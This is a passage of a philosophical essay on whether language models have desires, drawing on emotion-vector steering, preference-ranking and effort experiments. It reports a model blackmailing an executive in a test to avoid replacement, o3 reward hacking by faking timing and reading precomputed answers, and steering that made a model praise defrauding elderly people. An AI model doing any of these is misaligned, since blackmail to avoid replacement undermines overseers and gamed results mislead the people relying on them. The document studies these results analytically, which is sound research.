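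A language model can also learn without changes to its weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 70B could solve simple reinforcement learning problems using only its prompt. Its internal activity contained representations that closely matched temporal difference errors, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. When Demircan and colleagues altered these representations, the model's later errors and value estimates changed too.

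On the reward-based account, fixed weights therefore don't rule out desire. If a prompt describes a game in which some choices earn points, and the model uses its representation of the points to learn which choices to make, it might want points until the conversation ends. But, as with the reunion agent, the model may only be telling a story about a player who wants points. To support the claim that the model itself wants them, researchers would have to show that it treats the points as its own reward, and not just as part of the story.

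## Desire as feeling, and emotion representations in language models

On the reward-based account, a creature can want sunshine even if sunshine never pleases it. Affective accounts rule this out because they hold that desire is at least partly a feeling or a disposition to feel. If they are right, the robot that turns on radios wants nothing unless some of its states are pleasant or unpleasant, however well it has learned to find radios.

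### A disposition to be pleased

On the pleasure-based account, the pleasure depends on how things seem to the person who has the desire. If a mother wants her son to pass his driving test, a message that he has passed will please her even if the examiner sent it to the wrong family.

The pleasure-based account of desire separates wanting to do something from merely thinking that one should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a person who acts on a desire always enjoys the thing or looks forward to it, while a person who acts only on a judgement that it is good does not. If Kunal thought he should help at the soup kitchen but didn't look forward to it and wouldn't have minded missing it, the account implies that he didn't want to go.

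Galen Strawson defends the account partly by arguing that a state can't be a desire *for* anything without consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely connected with desire. He also appeals to his Weather Watchers, who have feelings about what happens but no disposition to act. Some people with brain injuries may be like this too.

One objection is that the mother is pleased *because* she wanted her son to pass. If satisfying a desire normally causes pleasure, the desire must be something other than the pleasure. Strawson can answer that a disposition differs from the events in which it shows itself, as a glass's fragility differs from its breaking.

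Carolyn Morillo can't give this answer, because she holds that desires are episodes of pleasure. She argued that desires must be distinct from actions because they explain actions non-trivially, and she took the release of dopamine to play this explanatory role. But the mother wants her son to pass the test throughout the anxious week before it, when she may feel no pleasure at all. Morillo could reply that the thought of his passing pleases the mother, but the mother might be too worried to enjoy even that thought, and want him to pass all the more.

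### Feelings that experience corrects

Peter Railton holds that a desire is an affective state that guides what a person does, and that experience can correct it. Suppose the idea of swimming in the sea appeals to a man on holiday. That appeal gets him to the beach and keeps him going when the path is steep. If the water turns out to be freezing and full of jellyfish, the idea will appeal to him less the next day.

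This is similar to how a robot revises a value estimate after a surprise, except that the change is in how attractive the man finds the idea of swimming. We can also say his desire misled him, since swimming was much less pleasant than its appeal had suggested. None of this requires him to have judged that swimming was good.

Morillo's account, read strictly, excludes every computer, because computers don't release dopamine. Strawson's explicitly requires consciousness, and Railton's requires it only if affective states must be conscious. Iwan Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, notes that some philosophers accept unconscious valence (pleasantness or unpleasantness that the subject doesn't experience), while many think valence must be felt. He uses "functional valence" for a state that plays the role of pleasantness or unpleasantness in a system, whether or not the system is conscious.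 If functional valence is enough for desire, an AI agent without consciousness could have desires even on an affective account.

### Does a feeling present its object as good?

Evaluativists about valence think an unpleasant feeling represents something as bad and a pleasant one represents something as good. The pain of a sprained ankle, for example, represents the ankle's condition as bad. Iwan Williams points out that evaluativists usually consider this kind of representation more basic than judgement, so a dog could have it without having the concept of badness.

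If evaluativism is true and a desire is a current feeling, then whatever a person wants appears good to her, as the guise of the good requires. Strawson's account would support only a weaker thesis, because someone can be disposed to be pleased by an outcome while feeling nothing about it now, like Thomas on his way to coffee.

Imperativists compare valence to a command. They think the pain in the ankle is more like "Keep your weight off it!" than like a report that something is wrong. Just as a soldier can receive an order without learning what justifies it, a feeling could move someone without presenting anything as good or bad. Other philosophers think that valence doesn't represent anything, and that a feeling has valence because of its role in the mind. If either group is right, an affective account of desire is not a version of the guise of the good.

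Painkillers are a problem for evaluativists. If pain in an ankle only represents the ankle as being in a bad condition, it gives a person a reason to rest the ankle. But a painkiller does nothing for the ankle, so the pain seems to give her no reason to take one. Kinakin (2026), in *Why representationalists can’t be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, makes a related argument against the view that the feel of an experience consists entirely in what it represents. On that view, a person who tries to attend to her experience of honey finds only the sweetness of the honey. Kinakin argues that people could not then be aware of their experiences in the way required to want them to stop or continue.

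Chris Heathwood instead explains pleasure by desire. On his view, a sensation is pleasant because the person who has it wants to be having it. This explains why people take painkillers, since someone in pain wants the sensation to end. But combining his view with an affective account of desire, which explains desire by pleasure, would be circular.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes between "liking", the pleasure an animal gets from something, and "wanting", how strongly the animal is drawn to it. He and his colleagues judge liking by facial reactions. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

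In one set of experiments, researchers destroyed most of the dopamine neurons that supply rats' reward systems. The rats stopped eating and would have starved with food in front of them, but they still licked their lips as before when sugar reached their tongues. In other experiments, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly, but their faces showed no more pleasure than usual and sometimes more disgust. Liking normally leads to wanting, but these results suggest that each can occur without the other.

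Both results count against Morillo's view. The starving rats are evidence against her claim that dopamine release is pleasure. And if the stimulated rats want the food they are eating, their desire isn't an episode of pleasure.

Strawson can say that the starving rat still wants sugar, because it remains disposed to enjoy it. The stimulated rat is a harder case for him, because he seems committed to saying that it doesn't want the food it is eagerly eating. He could reasonably reply that Berridge uses "wanting" as a technical term, and that not everything that pulls an animal towards food is a desire. But his pleasure-based account would still leave out much of what we use desire to explain, such as why one rat eats and the other doesn't.

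The stimulated rat is also a problem for good-based accounts if liking is how food comes to seem good to an animal. The rat would then be pursuing food that seems no better to it than before, or even bad. A defender could say that the pull itself makes the food seem good, but she would need evidence of this apart from the pull. Otherwise she is saying only that the rat is drawn to food. Railton's account allows a better description. Eating food it dislikes ought to make the rat less attracted to that food. When the stimulation keeps the attraction strong, the rat has a desire-like state that experience no longer corrects.

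### Hunger

In *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin (2017) argues that hunger is a basic drive and that drives are not desires, even though hunger is unpleasant, makes us look for food, and seems as clear a case of wanting as any. He relies partly on experiments on incentive learning, in which animals learn what a food is worth to them in a particular bodily state.

In a typical experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then let them eat their fill and count how often they press the lever when it no longer delivers anything. The rats press less than when they were hungry, but only if they have previously eaten that food while full. If hunger directly controlled the pressing, they would press less even without that experience. A rat apparently has to find out how the food tastes on a full stomach before its loss of hunger affects how hard it works for the food.

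This fits Railton's account well. Hunger changes how pleasant food is, the rat learns from that pleasure how attractive the food is, and that attraction then guides its behaviour. This also shows why hunger doesn't obviously support the guise of the good. Even if the discomfort of hunger presents the body's condition as bad, as an evaluativist might say, it doesn't follow that hunger presents food as good.

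Butlin's distinction might also apply to machines. Suppose a delivery robot follows a fixed routine that always sends it to the nearest charger when its battery is low. On a view like his, the routine would be more like a drive than a desire. A robot that tried several chargers and learned to favour the one that had worked best would be closer to having a desire, although it wouldn't need to enjoy anything to learn this way.

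### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Language models have no bodies, but they learn from a lot of text about people who are hungry, frightened or delighted. Representing what these people feel helps a model predict what they will do next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether they affect its choices.

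The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "blissful", "hostile" and "afraid". For each word, they had the model write short stories about a character who felt that way, 12 on each of 100 topics, and told it not to use the word or a direct synonym. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This left a pattern characteristic of that emotion, which they call an emotion vector. They also removed from the vectors patterns that varied in emotionally neutral text.

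The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user wrote that he felt great after taking some Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the dose. The "terrified" vector was much more active at a dangerous 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The main difference among the 171 vectors also matched valence, with a correlation of 0.81 for the 45 words that people had rated in an earlier study (1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship). Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since they expect a much simpler analysis of the words might show a similar structure.

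To study preferences, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model which of two it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs. They counted whichever of "A" and "B" the model gave the higher probability as its answer, and converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then asked "How would you feel about…?" for each activity and measured the activation of the emotion vectors while the model processed the description. An activity's Elo score had a correlation of 0.71 with activation of the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with activation of the "hostile" vector.

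| Activity | Preference score | "Blissful" | "Hostile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly admit being uncertain or possibly wrong | 2885 | 0.004 | −0.008 |
| Brainstorm wild and creative ideas | 2023 | 0.038 | −0.013 |
| Format data into tables and spreadsheets | 1374 | 0.008 | −0.009 |
| Work on something genuinely boring | 1159 | 0.023 | −0.024 |
| Help someone defraud elderly people | 583 | −0.009 | 0.022 |

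These correlations are strong but have many exceptions. Admitting uncertainty scored highest of all 64 activities but barely activated the "blissful" vector, while boring work activated it much more and scored low. The contrast between harmful and harmless activities also accounts for much of the pattern. Among the 48 activities that the researchers did not class as unsafe or misaligned, the published figures give correlations of only about 0.5 and −0.5. The vectors are therefore much worse at predicting which harmless activity the model will choose than whether it will reject a harmful one.

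To test whether the vectors affect the choices or only correlate with them, the researchers used steering, adding a vector to the model's activations to see how its output changes. They divided the activities into two groups of 32 and steered only while the model processed descriptions from one group. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, if two activities start level and one gains 212 points, the model should choose that one about 77% of the time. If it loses 303 points instead, the model should choose it about 15% of the time.

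Across the 35 vectors tested this way, the correlation between how well a vector predicted preference and how much steering with it changed preference was 0.85. This is good evidence that representations of emotion can influence this model's stated preferences among activities.

### Did steering change the appeal or the option?

A person might start to favour an unpleasant job because it now appeals to her or because she has misunderstood what it is. Similarly, steering could raise an activity's score by making the activity seem better or by garbling its description. In an appendix, Sofroniew and colleagues checked this by asking the model to describe some activities while steering it at different strengths, measured relative to the typical size of its activations.

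The model refused to give guidance on defrauding elderly people both without steering and at a steering strength of 0.1. At 0.3, with the "blissful" vector, it called defrauding them "a delightful and heartwarming activity". It apparently still recognized the activity but evaluated it differently. At 0.5, it wrote happily about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. The "hostile" vector had a similar effect. When the researchers asked about explaining science in simple terms, the model complained at 0.3 about having to "dumb it down", and at 0.5 it only insulted the user.

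The main experiment used a strength of 0.5, so some of the 212-point rise may have come from the model losing track of the activity and responding to something more cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering may confuse the model. Their examples don't prove that the model was equally confused when it chose between A and B, since describing an activity is a different task. To test this, researchers could ask the model factual questions about each option under the same steering, such as whether the activity is legal or who would lose money, and count only the choices for which it still answered correctly.

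The result at 0.3 is more interesting for the guise of the good. If a vector makes fraud look delightful to the model without changing what the model takes fraud to involve, this resembles an appearance of value. But the vector might only make cheerful words such as "delightful" more likely. A better test would be whether the new evaluation affects the model's reasoning. For example, the model might recommend the fraud to someone else, or stop counting the victims' losses as a reason against the fraud.

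### Whose feeling is it?

The same emotion vectors are active whether the feeling belongs to the user, a fictional character or the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues found different patterns for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker, but the model reuses both when the roles change, and they found no representation reserved for the Assistant. Iwan Williams therefore doubts that the vectors play the role of valence, because being in pain differs from thinking that someone else is. An actor playing an injured man must also keep the character's pain in mind without being hurt himself.

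The vectors also mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers tried to find a lasting record of each speaker's emotional state, but the best candidate worked mainly on the kinds of dialogue they had used to find it. A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while she reads a funny sentence. The researchers point out that a language model can look back at earlier text at any time, so it may not need a persistent state. But the mother in our example spends all week wanting her son to pass, and a vector that is active for a few words is not enough for a disposition like hers.

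The researchers also ran the preference test on the base model, before post-training turned it into an assistant. Its preferences correlated highly with the finished model's, except that post-training consistently made misaligned and unsafe activities less preferred. Much of the ranking may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people, or about how an assistant in a story would answer. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor whose grasp of a character's emotions affects the performance. This would explain how the emotion vectors can influence choices even if the model feels nothing. Anthropic says that none of the results show whether the model feels anything.

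Feeling also affects behaviour in ways that these choices did not test. Valence normally makes an animal seek more of what pleases it and less of what doesn't. It can also make the animal try to change the feeling, as when a person takes a painkiller. Iwan Williams finds little evidence that the valence of the emotion vectors has either effect. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that in living things, emotions shift attention and speed up decisions, and asks what it would take for a model's "functional emotions" to do the same.

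The vectors affect more than answers to questions about preference. In a simulated company, an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 22% of runs, and steering with the "desperate" vector made this more common. But steering with "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. If the difference between pleasant and unpleasant states drove the behaviour, we would expect these two vectors to have opposite effects. In the preference experiment, the model only had to pick a letter. It didn't have to do the activity, give up anything for it or work harder at it, so the results can't show whether the model would put more effort into the activities it ranks highly.

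### Attempts to repeat the results on open models

Anthropic doesn't release the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so other researchers have looked for similar vectors in models they can examine directly. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), the main dimension along which the vectors differed correlated with valence at 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that Hollowell also found separate dimensions for valence and for arousal, or intensity, in the base version of Gemma-2-27B. This structure therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's training, or even on training as an assistant.

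The effects of steering are less consistent. *The Geometry of Yes* reports that positive emotion vectors made Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B more sycophantic, as they had made Claude. The *Gemotions* project repeated the blackmail test on a compressed version of Gemma4-31B, with 100 runs for each condition. The model blackmailed someone in 86% of runs without steering and 89% when steered toward desperation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

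Hong's *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* repeats the preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The correlations were almost the same as in Claude, at 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". But steering with "content" lowered the scores of the steered activities by 4.6 points on average, and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Only 3 of the 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction.

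Hong regards this as strong evidence of a causal connection, because the size of each shift correlated closely with how well the vector predicted preference (−0.962). But the shifts are tiny. On the chess scale, 4.6 points would change a 50% chance of being chosen to about 50.7%. Hong suggests that Llama's safety training reversed the direction, because positive emotions made the model reject unsafe activities more strongly. Safety training alone can't explain the reversal, because in an earlier, smaller run on the same model, all ten vectors that Hong checked moved preferences in the expected direction.

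Where Hong added the vectors may matter more. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Hong steered at a single layer about two-thirds of the way through. Sofroniew and colleagues steered across several middle layers, and found that steering strongly affected Claude's preferences only there. It remains unclear whether the effect on preference is specific to Claude until someone repeats Hong's test in Llama's middle layers.

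Gilg and colleagues searched for preference directly instead of starting from emotions. As Iwan Williams describes their 2026 study, they found a pattern that tracked how much a model preferred each task, and steering with it changed which task Gemma-3-27B chose. The same method had no effect on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. When they removed the pattern from the model's activity, its ordinary choices hardly changed. So even if steering with a pattern changes a model's choices, the model may not normally rely on that pattern to make them.

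## Whether what a language model ranks highly also moves it

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose between activities in the emotion-vector experiments, it only had to pick a letter. People who prefer one outcome to another usually also try to bring it about. If a woman would much rather her brother passed his exams than won a raffle, we expect her to put more work into helping him revise than into buying him tickets. A language model might rank outcomes as consistently as she does without working any harder for the ones it ranks highest. Its ranking would then lack one of the main effects of desire.

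### From paired choices to a utility scale

Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models have coherent value systems. According to Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, they had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes described in words, and then fitted a utility scale to the choices. They used a method that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that each outcome has an average utility, μ, and that its appeal varies randomly around this average by an amount σ. The chooser picks whichever outcome appeals more at that moment, so

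*P*(*A* over *B*) = Φ([μ(*A*) − μ(*B*)] / √[σ(*A*)² + σ(*B*)²]).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It converts the gap in utility, measured in standard deviations of the noise, into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 84% and a gap of 2 about 98%.

Suppose the noise term is 1 for every pair, and a model chooses saving ten elephants over saving one elephant 84% of the time, and saving one elephant over saving one cockroach 84% of the time. Ten elephants are 1 unit above one elephant and 2 units above the cockroach, so the model should choose the ten elephants over the cockroach about 98% of the time. Researchers can test this prediction by leaving that pair out when they fit the scale. If the model's choices followed no single order, such predictions would often fail.

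Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made more coherent choices, and that these choices stayed consistent when the questions were translated or reworded. But a model can rank things consistently without wanting the higher-ranked ones more. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had models rank the same items by preference and alphabetically. The models did the alphabetical task almost perfectly, which isn't evidence that they wanted the items earlier in the alphabet more.

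### Writing for a prize

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model first chose between outcomes in four domains. Three domains concerned saving lives, and their outcomes varied in the number saved and in the religion, nationality or species of those saved. The fourth concerned political policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a separate scale to each model's choices in each domain, holding back 5% of the pairs. On average, the scales predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices correctly, and the least accurate of the 28 scales predicted 88.9%. The models also almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

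The models then did four writing tasks. The essay prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's essay won. Each model wrote one essay with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking at stake, and another on the same topic with an outcome from the bottom third. The other tasks were to write an abstract for a grant proposal, write a report on a technical incident, and translate a Chinese passage into English.

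Three further models judged which piece was better without knowing what either would have paid for. They saw every pair in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the first piece, and the majority verdict counted. There were 8,400 comparisons, 75 for each combination of model, task and domain. The panel picked a winner in 3,865 and declared the rest ties, which Zhou and Ackerman left out of the percentages.

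Zhou and Ackerman also compared other pairs of prompts, to find out whether anything could change the quality of the writing.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome, or a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An instruction to try as hard as possible, or none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" at the task, or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
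| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The versions produced for highly ranked and low-ranked outcomes each won about half the time, as expected if the outcome made no difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the highly ranked outcome. By contrast, telling the model to try harder produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28. Essays written under that instruction were about 17 words longer and used more rare words, while offering a highly ranked outcome added 0.3 words.

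Some of the preferences were odd, such as ranking one nationality above another, but often the highly ranked outcome was saving many lives and the low-ranked one was saving only one or two. When asked, the models always chose to save more people, yet their essays were no better when more lives depended on winning.

### Could the prize have mattered without showing?

Larger gaps in utility did not reliably lead to more wins, and a model wrote no better with 1,000 lives at stake than with nothing at stake, so the lack of effect probably wasn't due to the outcomes being too similar in value. Highly ranked outcomes did win 57.3% of the comparisons in the tenth with the largest gaps. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, Ackerman traces this to the policy domain, where the models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low. Together with the result for harmful outcomes,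 this suggests that bad outcomes can reduce a model's effort, though good ones do not increase it.

The models could write better than they did with an ordinary competition prompt, since telling them to try harder improved their writing. But when the prompt included a highly ranked outcome, their writing beat that from the ordinary prompt only 48.6% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the essay test with reasoning switched on, and it made no difference. Highly ranked outcomes also gave no advantage on a coding benchmark, but Ackerman reports that even strong encouragement had not raised scores there. On such a task, a model might care about the outcome and still have no way to do better.

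Using language models as judges is a limitation, since they may miss differences that a human editor would notice. But they could detect the effect of trying harder, so they would probably have noticed an effect of similar size from the prize. A more serious limitation is that Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models because of the cost, and those may behave differently.

A model might also not believe the prize is real, since few sponsors would save 1,000 lives because they liked an essay about cycle lanes. Even on the dispositional account, such a model could want to save the lives and still have no reason to improve its essay. When a reader of the post raised this objection, Ackerman answered that harmful outcomes affected the writing even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt. He added that in their written reasoning, the models were credulous much more often than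 suspicious.

The evidence from the written reasoning is more persuasive than that from harmful outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, such as funding biological weapons aimed at ethnic groups. Mentioning such weapons might disrupt a model's writing even if the model didn't believe that anyone would build them. Researchers could test belief directly by asking each model how likely the sponsor is to pay, then looking for an effect among the models that expect payment.

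The wording of the prompt is another possible cause. It included an instruction to leave the sponsor out of the essay and focus "solely on the essay topic", which a cooperative model might take as an instruction to ignore the prize. The instruction to try harder came at the end of the prompt, where no other instruction counteracted it. A better comparison would put the prize last as well, with only an instruction not to mention it in the essay.

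Even if the models believed the prize was real and paid attention to it, they might have wanted the outcome while something else controlled their effort. A conscientious surgeon operates as carefully on a man she dislikes as on a friend, though she may still have a preference between them. But if a surgeon told us that she could have done better, and that 1,000 lives had depended on it, we would doubt that she cared about those lives. The models' ordinary essays left room for improvement, so their behaviour is closer to the second surgeon's.

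### Does the ranking hold in another setting?

Zhou and Ackerman measured models' preferences with bare questions and then tested those preferences in a writing competition. If a model's ranking changes with the setting, an outcome it favoured when questioned may not be one it favours in the competition.

Trhlik and colleagues gave five models the same choices between outcomes in five settings. In one setting, the model saw only the question. In the other four, it had to choose as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 60.8% of the outcomes moved up or down by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings.

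The size of the preferences changed more than their order. Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many deaths averted in one region are worth one averted in another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing the modification of an AI system above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other settings.

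These shifts probably do not explain why the prize had no effect in the writing competition. They were largest among outcomes of similar kinds, such as averting a death in one place or another, whereas Zhou and Ackerman often compared saving many lives with saving one. Writing an essay is unlikely to reverse a preference for saving many. But the shifts make it harder to attribute a single set of desires to a model. They add to Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that a model's behaviour depends too much on the prompt, because the task changed, not just the wording. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a new setting changes what the model prefers or only what it thinks the user expects.

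### Advice, refusals and reading questions

An effect of preference might be easier to find in behaviour closer to the original question. Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, studied five frontier models from two companies, which they do not name. Each model compared 72 entities that people might donate to. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models for donation advice and gave them other tasks.

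All five models advised users to give to the entities the models themselves preferred. The correlation between a model's preferences and its advice was 0.94 to 0.98 when a user asked which of two entities to support, and 0.80 to 0.91 when the user asked how to divide $100,000. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

Giving advice is an action, and this advice would send money to the preferred entities if users followed it. But "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. A model that answered both by estimating which entity does more good would give matching answers even if it had no motivation to help either one. Similarly, a person can sincerely recommend a charity to a friend without ever donating to it.

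The refusals are more interesting because a model can refuse without comparing the two entities. However, if an entity is politically controversial, safety training might lead a model both to rank it low and to avoid the subject. The low ranking and the refusals would then be correlated, although neither caused the other. Slama and colleagues say their results are correlations and suggest steering as a way to look for causes.

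To measure effort, they used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular entity. Two of the five models answered slightly more accurately when the money would go to entities they preferred. A third showed the opposite pattern, but on the larger set of questions that result did not meet the threshold the researchers had chosen in advance. The other two showed no clear effect. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred.

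They also gave the models longer tasks that required tools, including security puzzles and questions that took several steps to answer. Here they compared each model's five favourite entities with its five least favourite and found no significant difference in performance. They caution that this part of the study could easily have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues think training in helpfulness may lead models to perform well regardless of who benefits. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to affect much else. Reducing helpfulness training should give the preferences more influence if that training is hiding them, but should make little difference if they are only associations.

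### What models choose when they can move around

Researchers set the task in the studies described so far, but Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three Claude models choose what to do. They first asked each model what it would most like to talk about. Claude Opus 4, for example, often named consciousness and creativity. The researchers then placed each model in a virtual building with four rooms of letters to read and answer. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

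Each model had ten sessions in which it could move freely. In another ten, after reading four letters, it had to pay to enter a room, 20 coins for the favourite topics and 2 for the criticism. In a further ten, it earned coins for entering a room, 20 for the criticism and 2 for the favourite topics. A model that chose letters at random would take about 25% of them from the favourite room.

| Share of letters on favourite topics | Free choice | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
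|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 comes closest to the pattern we would expect of a desire. It went to the topics it said it liked and mostly kept doing so when they cost more. Sonnet 4's preference was stronger at first but almost disappeared once coins were involved, and 3.7 Sonnet showed hardly any preference. So stated preferences can predict what a model does when it is free to choose, at least in some models.

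The coins are a weak test of how strong the preference was, because they had no other use and the models weren't told to save them. In the sessions where Tagliabue and Dung recorded the balance, Opus 4 started with 200 coins and never finished with fewer than 128, so it gave up nothing it needed. It also made mistakes about how many coins it had left. A stronger test would let the model spend coins on something it had separately ranked, or would charge so much that visiting its favourite room meant giving up the others.

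### The costs a model states and the costs it acts on

A model's choices can also differ from its account of what matters. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate prompts, they asked for the probability that the patient was ill and for how bad different mistakes would be relative to one another.

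We can infer from a model's probabilities and decisions how heavily it weighs each kind of error. Suppose a model cannot defer and rates missing an illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should then diagnose the illness whenever the probability is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harms of the two errors are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If it makes the diagnosis only above 25%, it is acting as if missing an illness were three times as bad. Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for preferences inferred from choices.

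The general costs the models stated matched between 24% and 58% of their decisions, depending on the model, while the costs inferred from their decisions matched between 61% and 82%. The inferred costs had an advantage, because Yamin and colleagues had fitted them to those same decisions. Even so, stated costs that match only about a quarter of a model's decisions are not a reliable guide to how it decides.

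The models tended to exaggerate how much worse it was to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm. They may have been repeating what people say about medical decisions, while something else determined what they did. To find out whether a model is moved by what it values, we therefore have to decide which evaluation we mean. What a model says about how bad each mistake is is clearly an evaluation, but it often fails to guide the model's decisions. The weights inferred from those decisions describe them better, but they summarise the model's behaviour, and the model may contain no representation of one mistake as worse than another.

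### Which claim about desire does this test?

If judging one outcome better than another were enough to make a model want it more, every model that ranked saving 1,000 people above saving one would want to save the 1,000 more. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that some models make this judgement without being moved by it. This is evidence that the judgement isn't enough, provided that the ranking expresses an evaluation and that wanting something normally makes an agent work harder for it.

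A defender of sufficiency could deny either condition. The model may be predicting which outcome a decent person would choose, without evaluating anything itself. Or it may want to save the lives but lack the motivation, as Gregory says of Sally, who wants to stop smoking but keeps smoking. The second reply is harder to accept. Sally is frustrated that she keeps smoking, and addiction explains why she does. Unless something similar is true of the models, they seem more like Archer's psychopath, who is convinced he has a reason to stop torturing animals but has no desire to stop.

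The results do not count against the claim that evaluation is *necessary* for wanting something. A defender of the guise of the good can agree that the models rank outcomes without wanting them.

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether two abilities are separate. A patient who can understand speech but not produce it shows that understanding is not enough for speaking. To show that speaking doesn't depend on understanding, they also need a patient who can produce speech but not understand it. Finding both patients is called a double dissociation. For desire, the missing case is an agent that is moved towards an outcome in which it sees nothing good.

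### Cheating that the user did not want

Models that cheat while acknowledging that they shouldn't might seem to provide this case. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, an OpenAI model, cheated on programming tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In one task, o3 had to write a program that ran quickly on a graphics processor. Its code instead found and returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated, and interfered with the timer so that the program appeared almost infinitely fast. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

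Instructions made little difference. In a related task, METR ran each version of the prompt 20 times. With the original prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs, and when told to use only methods the designer was likely to have intended, it planned to cheat in 95% (results reprinted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). The difference is only three runs, so it may be chance, but the instruction clearly did not stop the cheating.

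Something in o3 plausibly disposes it to seek high scores, since it used different methods in different tasks, such as replacing the operation that compares two answers or altering the program that marks them. This is more like John trying something else when cooking fails to impress Janet than like repeating a single fixed trick. But some of o3's behaviour looks more like habit. In one task, it often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR suggests that o3 may have picked this up by cheating during training, much as Setiya's man learned to put coins in a pencil sharpener. The mistake doesn't prove that o3 had no goal, because an agent with a goal can also look for something that isn't there.

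The bigger difficulty is that o3's "no" answered a question about the *user's* intention. A shoplifter can tell you that the shop doesn't want him to take the whisky and still see plenty of good in taking it. o3 would be a counterexample to the guise of the good only if it saw nothing good at all in the cheating. In its notes on the code, o3 described the program as "ultra-fast" and wrote that it avoids a demanding computation, which suggests that it did see some good in it. These are the kind of answers Anscombe was looking for when she asked what someone wants a thing for. Perhaps o3 was only writing the comments that programmers usually write and saw no merit in speed, but then its "no" might also be only what people usually say when asked about cheating.

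A model that cheated while calling its cheating wrong would not refute the guise of the good, because it might only be showing weakness of will, which most defenders of that view accept. And o3 did not always admit a conflict, since on some tasks it consistently said that its cheating was what the user intended. Counts of how often models cheat are even less useful here. NIST, the US standards agency, classifies behaviour as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, and does not try to establish what the model understood.

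### Closer candidates

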